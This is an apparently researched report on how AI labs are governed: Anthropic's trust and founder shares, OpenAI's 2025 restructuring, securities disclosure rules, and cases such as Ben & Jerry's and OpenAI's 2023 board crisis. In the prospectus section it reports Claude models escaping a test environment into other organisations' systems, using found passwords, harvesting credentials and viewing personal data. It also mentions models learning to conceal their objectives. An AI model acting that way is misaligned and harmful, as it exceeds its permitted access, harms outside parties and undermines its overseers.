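Once Class F is gone, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The board will split into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year, so a hostile investor might be able to replace only one of the three non-Trust directors at each annual meeting. KSL notes that large American companies have mostly given up staggered boards like this because staggered terms make directors less responsive to shareholders.

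The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust will be the strongest party once the co-founders have gone. Anthropic has also planned for Class T ending up with someone who doesn't share its mission, in which case directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

### If an activist bought every public share

Suppose an investor who thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety buys every Class A share that the co-founders don't own. The purchase would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and give the investor most of the voting stock that carries a claim on profits.

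The investor would still lose every general vote, because all the Class A shares together have at most 49.9% of the votes and the co-founders own some of those shares. The investor couldn't elect a single director or remove Amodei as chief executive, so the company is very well protected against a takeover.

If the co-founders split, however, Class F would follow the Class A vote, and the investor could choose three directors and win the general resolutions. The Trust would still choose the other four directors, so the investor's choices would be a minority on the board.

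The investor would have some minor legal rights. Delaware law gives a class of shares its own vote on charter amendments that would damage that class's particular rights, so the investor could block a few of them. After holding more than 10% of the stock for a year, the investor could also sue to enforce the trust agreement, but that would be of little use to an investor who wants less spending on safety.

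The investor's strongest option would be to sell its shares. This would push down the price and reduce the wealth of Anthropic's employees, who might then press the company to change course. The documents prevent shareholders from voting out the board, but they can't protect it from pressure from staff.

### If the Trust and the co-founders disagreed over a release

Now suppose that the co-founders want to release a powerful model in two weeks and the trustees think it is too dangerous.

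The Trust can't directly forbid the release. Anthropic states in its prospectus that neither the Trust nor its trustees have authority over daily management or strategy, although it described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" when Bernanke joined. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment and release plans are good enough.

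The policy makes an exception when Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because its model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. In that case, Sharma explains, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. A lab is quite likely to rely on this argument when its rivals are close behind, so the trustees might well get a veto over the release. But this power comes from a company policy, which is easier to rewrite than a charter.

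In other cases, the trustees would have to go through the board:

1. The trustees agree among themselves. With four in office, they could split two against two.
2. They fill the empty seat on the board. Sharma reports that one of the Trust's seats requires additional approval, which could slow them down or give someone else a veto.
3. They ask their directors to stop the release, and replace any who refuse. The Trust can't give these directors orders, because directors owe their duties to the company whoever elected them.
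4. The board votes four to three to delay the release. If Amodei goes ahead anyway, the board can dismiss him.

The Trust should win if it is united and has enough time. With only two weeks' notice, the co-founders would probably win, because the model could be on sale before a new director had read the test results. If the seat stayed empty and the old tie-break rule still applied, a three-three board split would leave the decision to Amodei.

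The co-founders would be in a weaker position if they wanted to delay a new model and the Trust wanted to release it. Executives can slow a project in many ways that a board would struggle to detect, but the Trust could eventually replace them. The documents don't require the trustees to be more cautious than the co-founders. Bernanke, for example, might put more weight on the model's economic benefits.

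It is unclear who would have the last word. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit rule that would leave such a decision to the board. Dismissing the chief executive could also cause a staff revolt like the one that brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, and trustees who expected one might never use the power.

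### If the co-founders and employees turned on the Trust

The co-founders can't remove the trustees on their own, since Class F shareholders have no say over the Trust's directors. If Mowshowitz is right, they can overrule the Trust with the employees' support, although the Trust could probably make the process slow and public.

It is unclear how large a majority of employees is required, and a co-founder who needs half of the staff has a much easier task than one who needs nine-tenths. It is also unclear whether Class A holders must agree. If they must, large investment funds could protect the Trust by voting against the change, even though they can't win any ordinary vote.

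There is a good argument for giving employees this role. They understand the technology, many joined for the mission, and they might refuse to help co-founders who had plainly abandoned it. Under the 2023 design, by contrast, investors with no particular interest in safety might have removed the Trust.

But the co-founders and employees also stand to gain the most from a high share price. Anthropic gave power over the board to the trustees because they have no such stake. An override that depends on employees is a good safeguard against bad trustees, but it is weakest when a safety decision would cost employees a lot of money.

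The threat of an override could affect the Trust before anyone votes. Trustees who know that the staff could remove their powers may object only when they expect some of the staff to agree.

### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a commercial arm. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received a 26% stake and can appoint and remove every director of the company, a power confirmed in an agreement with California's attorney general.

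The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities. Either could therefore have gone to court to block the restructuring if they thought it would misuse the nonprofit's assets, and each set conditions for not objecting.

The Foundation has more formal power over OpenAI than the Trust has over Anthropic, because it chooses the whole board and has no founders' share to contend with. But it also has a large financial interest in the company. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI sought in its latest private round, a 26% stake would be worth about $325 billion, and a 10% fall in the company's value would cost the Foundation more than $32 billion that it could otherwise spend on charitable work. Its directors have to weigh this loss when they consider a delay, while Anthropic's trustees have nothing comparable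 to lose.

### Safety decisions at OpenAI

The attorneys general also required OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual duty in a public benefit corporation, which lets directors balance the two. For example, a director at Anthropic may vote for a release partly because shareholders need the revenue, but a director at OpenAI may not do so if the question is one of safety.

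The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as a safety question. A decision about when to release a model usually involves test results, customers, computing costs and competitors. The board might treat the test results as a safety question and the release date as a commercial one, and then choose an earlier date for the revenue. The rule will be most useful when a safety team has formally objected, because the directors would then find it hard to claim that the decision wasn't about safety.

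Before a release, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. Under the agreement with California, the committee can require changes to safety procedures or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

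In a dispute two weeks before a release, this committee would be in a much better position than Anthropic's trustees because it could order a halt without first changing the board. If the company ignored the order, the Foundation could replace the directors, and the attorneys general could take action over the broken agreement.

The main weakness is that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. They would be overruling managers they supervise as company directors and probably know well. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for people in both roles, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

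OpenAI has taken some steps to reduce the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Two such directors can raise objections, but they can't outvote a larger group that sits on both boards.

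Aprill thinks the conditions are better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She adds that outsiders can't easily tell how well OpenAI is governed, because it doesn't have to publish much. The public might never learn that the committee had ordered a halt and the company had obeyed, or that the committee had failed to order one.

### What a listing could change at OpenAI

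If OpenAI sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 23.4%. This wouldn't weaken its power over the board, which doesn't depend on how many shares it owns. It would receive a smaller part of future profits, though its shares might be worth more if OpenAI used the money well.

The greater risk is that OpenAI changes who controls it in order to go public. Its bankers will want to know how many investors would pay less for a company whose safety committee can halt a release at any time. Jesse Fried predicts that rivals without such safeguards will take the business that a lab with them gives up. Investors who agree would expect a halt to drive away OpenAI's customers without making the world much safer. OpenAI could then raise more money by narrowing the committee's powers before the IPO, or by giving its founders or executives special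 shares like Anthropic's.

Anthropic's IPO is some evidence against this worry. Investors paid more than the advertised price for shares that gave them almost no say in a company where a trust can choose most of the directors. But the Trust has no general power to halt a release, so investors may have judged that it would cost them little. OpenAI's committee threatens revenue more directly.

OpenAI would also need to deal with the attorneys general before it changed the conditions they set. Both offices have an interest in defending an agreement they negotiated in public. A founders' share like Class F would be especially hard to reconcile with that agreement, because the Foundation could no longer appoint and remove every director if founders elected some of them. A listing could make the Foundation's formal powers harder to use without changing them, since an immediate fall in the share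 price, and perhaps lawsuits, would then follow a halt.

### Freedom from investors, and from everyone else

Supporters of Anthropic's structure see it as the best available answer to stock market pressure. The company has raised more than $100 billion from investors who can't vote to fire its chief executive, replace its board or sell the company. The co-founders can accept several bad quarters without losing control. No single person has the final say, unlike at SpaceX, where Musk controls the vote.

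The other reading is that four people can control the general vote indefinitely and no outsider can remove them. The public has even less say than the shareholders. Anthropic calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but that is the company's opinion of its own leaders. The co-founders helped choose the first trustees, and new trustees are chosen in consultation with the company. Frazier calls relying on five trustees for such important decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

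Share structures that favour insiders are common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Anthropic is unusual because it combines founder control with a separate trust. In theory, the Trust protects the public from the co-founders, who protect the company from investors.

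The co-founders' side of that design is much stronger than the Trust's. Their 50.1% applies automatically in every general vote. The Trust has to find directors, keep the seats filled, act before a decision is final and avoid provoking the employees who could help overrule it. It left one of its four seats empty for at least four months before the listing, while Anthropic was deciding how much power the co-founders would have.

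OpenAI's safety committee has a clear power to halt a release, and its Foundation doesn't share control with the founders. But the people who hold these powers are closer to the business than their counterparts at Anthropic, and the Foundation's wealth depends on that business.

While Class F lasts, Anthropic's safety commitments therefore depend mostly on what the co-founders want. Amodei could postpone a training run in November without asking shareholders, and they couldn't stop him if he decided to end the delay early.

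## What listing makes a lab reveal, and who can enforce it

Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote the co-founders, but they can sell their shares, or sue if the company misled them. Their ability to do either well depends on what they know about the company. Supporters of listing argue that securities law makes a lab tell the public more and penalizes it for lying. That is largely true of a lab's finances and ownership, but much less true of its safety work.

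### What the prospectus added

Anthropic's prospectus and its exhibits disclosed its accounts, computing commitments and trust agreement, as well as news about regulation and security. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, had sent Anthropic a compulsory request for information that month, partly about product safety. Anthropic also disclosed that it had postponed training its next base model for more than a month while it improved its defences against theft, and warned that similar pauses could delay revenue.

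The prospectus also described four incidents in which Claude models got out of a test environment and into other organisations' computers. An error during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. In one case, a model used a password it found to take control of a system, then gathered more passwords, changed settings and viewed someone's personal data. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight.

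Anthropic had already described three of these incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), although Almazora calls them all previously undisclosed. SecurityWeek had also reported the fourth before the filing. Anthropic missed that incident in its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, and found it in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. OpenAI had disclosed a breakout by its own models on 21 July. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident involving Claude on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

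Anthropic and OpenAI were both private when they disclosed the incidents, so a lab can admit to a serious failure without being listed. But both had already sent draft prospectuses to the SEC and may have expected to describe the incidents to investors eventually.

### Long warnings in soft language

Anthropic's risk factors, the part of a prospectus that lists what could go wrong, run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic says its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover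 a catastrophic accident.

Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot". He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and understates how much profit it would give up for safety. Amodei has been blunter elsewhere and, as Nolan notes, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

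Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic counts harm to the public only where it might become a cost to the company. For example, the prospectus mentions once that people may rely too much on AI, but never that workers may lose their skills as a result. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the harm its products do to everyone else.

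The usual reply is that a prospectus exists to warn buyers of shares and to protect the company from lawsuits. Finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a wide range of risks before an IPO. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) accepts that the warnings are there for these reasons, but objects that nobody asked the rest of the public whether it accepted the risk.

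This reply explains why the warnings are long better than it explains why they are softly worded. A shareholder who loses money will find it harder to sue if the company had warned of exactly that danger, so a lab worried only about shareholder lawsuits should describe the danger bluntly and say plainly that it may sacrifice profit for safety. But people injured by a model could use a blunt warning as evidence that the lab knew the risk. Anthropic says in the prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A franker account might also have lowered the price investors would pay for its shares.

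In its IPO filing, Anthropic told prospective investors that its caution could cost them money. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned its position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic also described its dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

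The SEC reviews a prospectus before the sale, but it doesn't vouch for the contents. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

### What a listed lab must keep reporting

After listing, a US company files three main kinds of report:

- An annual report (Form 10-K) contains audited accounts and an updated list of risks. Anthropic's first is due by the end of March 2027.
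- A quarterly report (Form 10-Q) contains unaudited accounts, important new lawsuits and any material changes to the risks.
- An event report (Form 8-K) is usually due within four business days of certain events, such as the departure of a chief executive or a major new contract.

None of these forms has an item for dangerous AI capabilities. Whether a lab has to report a problem depends mainly on whether it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both how likely it is and how large it would be.

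Suppose a lab worth $2 trillion finds that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon. It estimates a 1% chance that it will have to withdraw the model, which would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion, or 0.05% of the lab's value, so its lawyers could reasonably call the finding immaterial. The harm to people outside the company might be far larger, but it counts toward materiality only to the extent that investors would care about it or the lab would have to pay for it.

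Even a material result may stay secret for a while, because US law doesn't require companies to disclose all material information as soon as they learn it. A company must disclose it when a specific rule requires it, or when leaving it out would make the company's other statements misleading. Until the company discloses the information, its executives can't legally trade on it.

| Event | Would a listed lab have to report it? |
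|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights of its best model | Yes, within four business days of deciding that the theft is material |
| Its model breaks into another company's computers during a test | Not automatically, but it must report material costs or lawsuits |
| A test before release finds a dangerous capability | Not automatically |
| It breaks a published safety commitment | Not automatically, but repeating the commitment to investors could be fraud |
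| Its chief executive resigns | Yes, within four business days |

The first two rows differ because the event report on cybersecurity covers attacks on a company's own systems. California's SB 53 fills some of the gaps by requiring large developers, listed or not, to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But most of the incidents it covers involve death or injury, so the law would also miss many alarming test results.

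In 2024 Alphabet settled a shareholder lawsuit for $350 million over a problem it had kept quiet about. Google had discovered in March 2018 that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Alphabet left the flaw out of its next two quarterly reports and told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed. Shareholders sued after the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that Alphabet might have misled them by describing such problems only as possibilities.

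A listed lab that warns of accidents in general terms therefore has good reason to disclose the ones it has already had. But the penalty in the Google+ case came almost six years after the discovery, and $350 million was a small sum for Alphabet.

### What a shareholder must prove

Investors have the strongest claim when the prospectus was wrong. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, they have to show that it contained a material false statement or left out something needed to make it accurate, but not that the company lied on purpose. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they checked carefully, but the company can't use that defense.

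The offering price limits damages under Section 11. If Anthropic's shares fell to $60 because of an error in the prospectus, an investor who paid $83 in the IPO could claim up to $23 a share. For all 1,127 million shares in the offering, that would be about $26 billion. An investor who paid $111.50 when trading opened would lose $21.50 a share if the price fell to $90, but could recover nothing because $90 is above the offering price. Anthropic closed its first day at $97.17, so investors could not have recovered damages under Section 11 that evening even if the prospectus had contained errors.

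People who bought on the exchange also have to trace their shares to the IPO. Tracing them may be difficult even for those who bought on the first day, because some employees could already sell shares that weren't part of the offering.

For later statements, shareholders mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud, which covers private companies as well. They have to prove that:

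1. The company made a false or misleading statement about a material fact.
2. It knew the statement was misleading, or was extremely reckless.
3. Investors relied on the statement. Courts usually presume this when shares trade in an active market, because the price reflects what the company has said.
4. The truth caused the investors' loss when it came out.

The second point is especially hard to prove. Shareholders must set out specific evidence of the company's state of mind before they can demand its internal documents. If a lab lied about a secret test, shareholders would probably need an employee or a leak to provide that evidence.

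Listing makes the most difference to the third point. Someone suing a private company for fraud usually has to show that they personally relied on what it told them. Millions of shareholders in a listed company can sue together over one false statement without each having to show this, which makes the case worth a lawyer's time.

### Why precise promises are riskier

Courts dismiss many suits over safety claims because the claims were too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Lawyers call such statements puffery. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by Tesla shareholders who said the company and Musk had exaggerated the safety and abilities of its self-driving software. The judge found that some of the statements were too vague and others were about future plans.

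Suppose one lab tells investors that it is "deeply committed to safety", and another says that outsiders test every model for at least four weeks before release. If both secretly cut testing to one week, a court could easily find the second lab's statement false, but not the first's. A lawyer would advise the second lab to promise less, or to add that it may change its policy at any time.

A promise also isn't fraudulent just because the company later breaks it. Shareholders would have to show that the lab never meant to keep the promise, or claimed to be keeping it after it had stopped. The law therefore allows a lab to abandon a sincere commitment if it does so openly.

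Liability can also make precise statements more useful. In Stein's model, a lab gets no credit for testing that investors can't see. If the lab could be sued for lying about its tests, investors would have more reason to believe what it said about them. An honest lab might then choose to be precise. It is unclear whether this benefit outweighs lawyers' preference for vagueness, but that probably depends on how much customers and investors care about testing.

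The SEC can bring a case even when shareholders can't. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, the company called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", although its own review had already found a continuing safety problem with a flight-control system. A second 737 MAX crashed a few months later. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's claim that it had misled investors, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC brings such cases only if its leaders choose to, and this one was meant to protect Boeing's shareholders rather than its passengers.

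### Rules that are getting looser

Since 2025, US regulators have moved towards requiring less of listed companies. In September 2025, President Trump called for companies to report every six months instead of every quarter, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, supported giving them the choice. Half-yearly reports might ease the pressure to meet short-term forecasts, but they would also let a lab wait longer to disclose problems. A problem discovered in January might first appear in a regular report in August rather than May.

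The SEC also said in September 2025 that it would no longer delay a company's IPO for requiring shareholders to arbitrate disputes. Companies can use arbitration to prevent shareholders from suing as a group, and a person who lost $2,000 would rarely find it worthwhile to bring a claim alone. Arbitration is also private, so the public might never see the evidence.

This matters less for Anthropic and OpenAI because a 2025 change to Delaware law appears to prevent companies from forcing such claims into arbitration. SpaceX, a Texas company, has more freedom to do so. If disclosure is the best argument for listing a lab, the case for listing is weaker when the lab's shareholders can't go to court.

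### Employees who report problems

Once a lab is listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects its employees from retaliation if they tell a manager or the government about suspected fraud against shareholders. The act also requires the board's audit committee to set up a way for staff to raise accounting concerns anonymously.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report fraud. It probably covers a researcher who reports that the company told investors it had run a test it never ran, but not one who tells a manager that a model is unsafe. Employees can therefore report more under the law's protection if their lab has said more about its safety work.

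Other protections also apply to private labs. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, so a fine the size of Boeing's could earn someone $20 million to $60 million. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, which is more directly useful to a worried safety researcher than anything that comes with a listing.

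### Votes on AI risk

Shareholders of a listed company can ask for a vote on a proposal, such as one requesting a report on the risks of the company's AI. The votes below are from the first two years in which AI was a regular subject of shareholder proposals at the large technology companies.

| Company and meeting | Proposal | Votes in favour | Founders' voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | 21% | Small |
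| Amazon, May 2024 | Board committee on AI | 10% | Well under half |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 17% | About 61% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 18% | About 51% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the sources of AI training data | 36% | Small |

Founders decided the results at Meta and Alphabet. If Zuckerberg cast his 61% against the proposal, the 17% in favour came from the remaining 39%, so at least two-fifths of the other votes supported it. At Alphabet, the equivalent figure is more than a third. The proposals at Amazon and Microsoft had no founder to block them, but they also failed because most large investors voted against them.

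Shareholder proposals are usually only requests, which the board may ignore even if they pass. A large vote in favor can still embarrass a board into acting. At Anthropic, the co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote, which is enough to defeat any proposal.

Getting a proposal to a vote has also become harder. A company that wanted to leave one out used to ask the SEC's staff whether it had good grounds. In November 2025 the staff said they would stop answering most such questions for the coming season, so companies could largely decide for themselves and wait to see if anyone sued. Texas now lets companies based there require a proposer to own $1 million of stock or 3% of the shares. Under the federal rule, $25,000 of stock is enough if held for a year. People who bought at least $25,000 of Anthropic shares in the IPO will qualify in November 2027, too late for that year's annual meeting if it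 takes place in the spring.

### What investors asked

Disclosure can make a lab safer through the stock market only if investors want to know about safety, and there is little sign that prospective investors asked Anthropic much about it. Gizmodo's *Anthropic is reportedly being upfront with would be investors about AI backlash*, citing CNBC, describes meetings in San Francisco where the finance chief, Krishna Rao, took questions before the prospectus came out. The company planned to warn investors about public hostility to AI and data centres. An anonymous summary, 0dev's *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Lists Public Resistance to AI as Key Risk*, says investors asked about competition, the pressure open-source models put on profits, and delays in building infrastructure.

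This is weak evidence, since investors may have asked other questions that nobody reported. Some analysts did take an interest in safety. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes advised investors to check the prospectus for serious safety incidents and details of testing and monitoring. Rolfes's reasons were commercial, since an accident could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of customers' trust.

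Now that Anthropic is listed, Rao has to be more careful in such meetings. Under the SEC's fair disclosure rule, a company that gives one investor material information must generally give it to everyone, unless that investor has agreed to keep it confidential. A fund that asks why the company cut a test short may therefore get a less candid answer than a private lab would have given.

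## Case histories of companies with a mission

Neither Anthropic's trustees nor OpenAI's safety committee has publicly stopped anything that investors badly wanted. Several older companies also promised to serve a social purpose alongside profit, and some later had to choose between the two. For each company, the useful questions are what protected the mission, where the pressure came from, who made the decision and what happened to the mission.

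### Ben & Jerry's as a listed company

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They paid livable wages, opposed giving growth hormones to dairy cows and supported progressive causes. Fried and Reiter recount in their study of mission guardians that the company went public in 1984, selling $750,000 of shares to Vermont residents to pay for a factory. Cohen and Greenfield kept control through shares with extra votes.

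By 1999 the shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever, the British consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000 for $326 million.

*The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012), by the law professors Antony Page and Robert Katz, disputes the common belief that the law forced the directors to take the highest bid. It argues that the company had strong defences against a takeover and that its board chose to sell. Vermont had changed its law in 1998 so that directors of listed companies could consider employees, the community and the benefits of staying independent. The low share price made a sale tempting but, if Page and Katz are right, didn't compel it, and the case shows that founders' votes protect a mission only while the founders are willing to use them.

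### An independent board inside Unilever

To close the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual board with 11 seats. Unilever filled two, and the other nine went to independent directors who chose their own successors. Only a majority of the independent directors could remove one of them. They had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand's integrity, and they could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably thought would damage the brand.

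Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all employees reported. The independent directors could therefore object to a decision, but they had no staff of their own to carry out a different one.

The arrangement lasted about two decades without open conflict, although the directors sometimes considered suing. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, Unilever kept the factory open because the directors objected.

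### The dispute over sales in Israel

In May 2021 the board of Ben & Jerry's decided that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Avi Zinger, who had held the licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s, couldn't stop supplying the settlements, because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location. In July the company therefore announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the independent directors publicly disowned the statement.

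Most of the pressure fell on Unilever. Zinger sued, US senators complained, and states with laws against boycotting Israel sold almost $1 billion of Unilever's shares and bonds, according to Gioino. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor (someone who buys a stake in a company and presses it to change), advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022.

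Unilever had already settled with Zinger in June 2022, giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in both Israel and the West Bank. The independent directors had tried to end his sales, but their attempt led to a settlement that made him an owner rather than a licensee.

The directors sued, and in December 2022 Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. The two sides were soon back in court over whether Unilever had paid, and an arbitrator upheld Unilever's refusal to fund two of the groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, had chosen.

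### What is left of the board

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which is also listed. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that immediately made Mittal and two other independent directors ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.

The former directors challenged these changes in court. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth, as Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports. He held that the sale agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even in disputes over who sits on the board. They can still contest the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments in their own names.

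Days later, the company named three new independent directors and said it would replace its charitable foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn*) that the appointments were improper and that the "heart and soul" of the company was at stake. A company spokesperson replied that the appointments gave the company the governance the sale agreement requires. The existing foundation had warned in July that it might be unable to keep operating unless Magnum restored its funding, though Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in December (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns*).

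The independent directors' powers looked strong on paper and held through 21 years of mostly private disagreement. They proved weak in open conflict because the owner employed the staff, paid the bills and had more freedom to go to court. The people charged with protecting a lab's mission need an enforceable right to their powers.

### Too little or too much

Fried and Reiter use this case to build a general theory of guardians who choose their own successors. A company that appoints such guardians must believe that it should serve society as well as shareholders, that directors chosen by investors won't do this, and that guardians who answer to nobody will.

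Critics usually say that guardians will do too little. A lab needs investors' money, its partners' computers and the goodwill of its founders and employees, so its guardians will give way whenever the mission becomes expensive. Fried and Reiter agree that this may happen, but add that guardians may also do too much. Investors can't dismiss them, and no pay scheme can reward them for success because benefit to humanity is harder to measure than profit. Guardians may therefore greatly harm investors for a poor reason, or for a good reason but with a hopeless plan.

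If guardians harm investors but advance the mission, the arrangement has arguably worked as intended. Fried and Reiter count it as a clear failure only if the guardians also undermine the mission, which they call "double trouble". They find three companies that have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission could conflict sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. In their view, double trouble occurred at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI.

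Fried and Reiter recommend letting a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians, as Anthropic's original design did. They accept that this would make guardians more likely to do too little. They don't claim that guardians always fail, and they don't claim to know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians. They doubt that OpenAI's present directors will cause another crisis soon, but expect the risk to grow as new people replace them. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, probably nobody foresaw that the ice cream company's directors would later fight Unilever over sales in the West Bank.

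### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the company, and investors could not remove the directors. OpenAI capped investors' profits and had told them to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". The board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors (Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley).

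On 17 November the board met without Brockman and dismissed Altman in a video call, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit company, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the announcement. Brockman resigned the same day. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, became interim chief executive, and two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

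Microsoft and other investors, led by Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that they couldn't have a duty to let the company die. One of them answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

The employees' threat to leave for Microsoft decided the dispute. Fried and Reiter count 700 signatures from 770 employees, slightly more than Fan and Nguyen do, but by either count at least nine in ten signed. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, even though he had taken part in the dismissal. On 22 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director to keep a seat, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

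This outcome fits the theory well. The directors put all the investors' money at risk, and Altman stayed. Murati and Sutskever, whom Fried and Reiter describe as among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to found competing labs. "All the board members who cared about safety are gone," Fried told Gioino.

OpenAI was private throughout, so public shareholders played no part in the outcome. Its investors had no votes, so the board could survive their anger, but it couldn't run a lab without researchers. Ben & Jerry's directors had much weaker legal powers and lost for a similar reason, because the people who did the work took orders from someone else.

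### Other explanations

Some evidence suggests that the OpenAI directors weren't acting mainly to protect safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for OpenAI's new board and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Any board may dismiss a chief executive it doesn't trust. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have had other motives, but argue that the damage was the same whatever they intended.

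Toner and McCauley drew a different lesson from their defeat, arguing in a 2024 essay for *The Economist* that the profit motive is too strong for AI companies to be trusted to govern themselves, and that governments must regulate them. On that view, the board members had too little real power to do their job, so letting investors dismiss them would make the problem worse.

It is also hard to tell whether the dismissal made OpenAI less safe, because nobody can observe what the company would have become if the board had done nothing. Sutskever might have left anyway, and his new lab, Safe Superintelligence, has avoided the commercial race he disliked.

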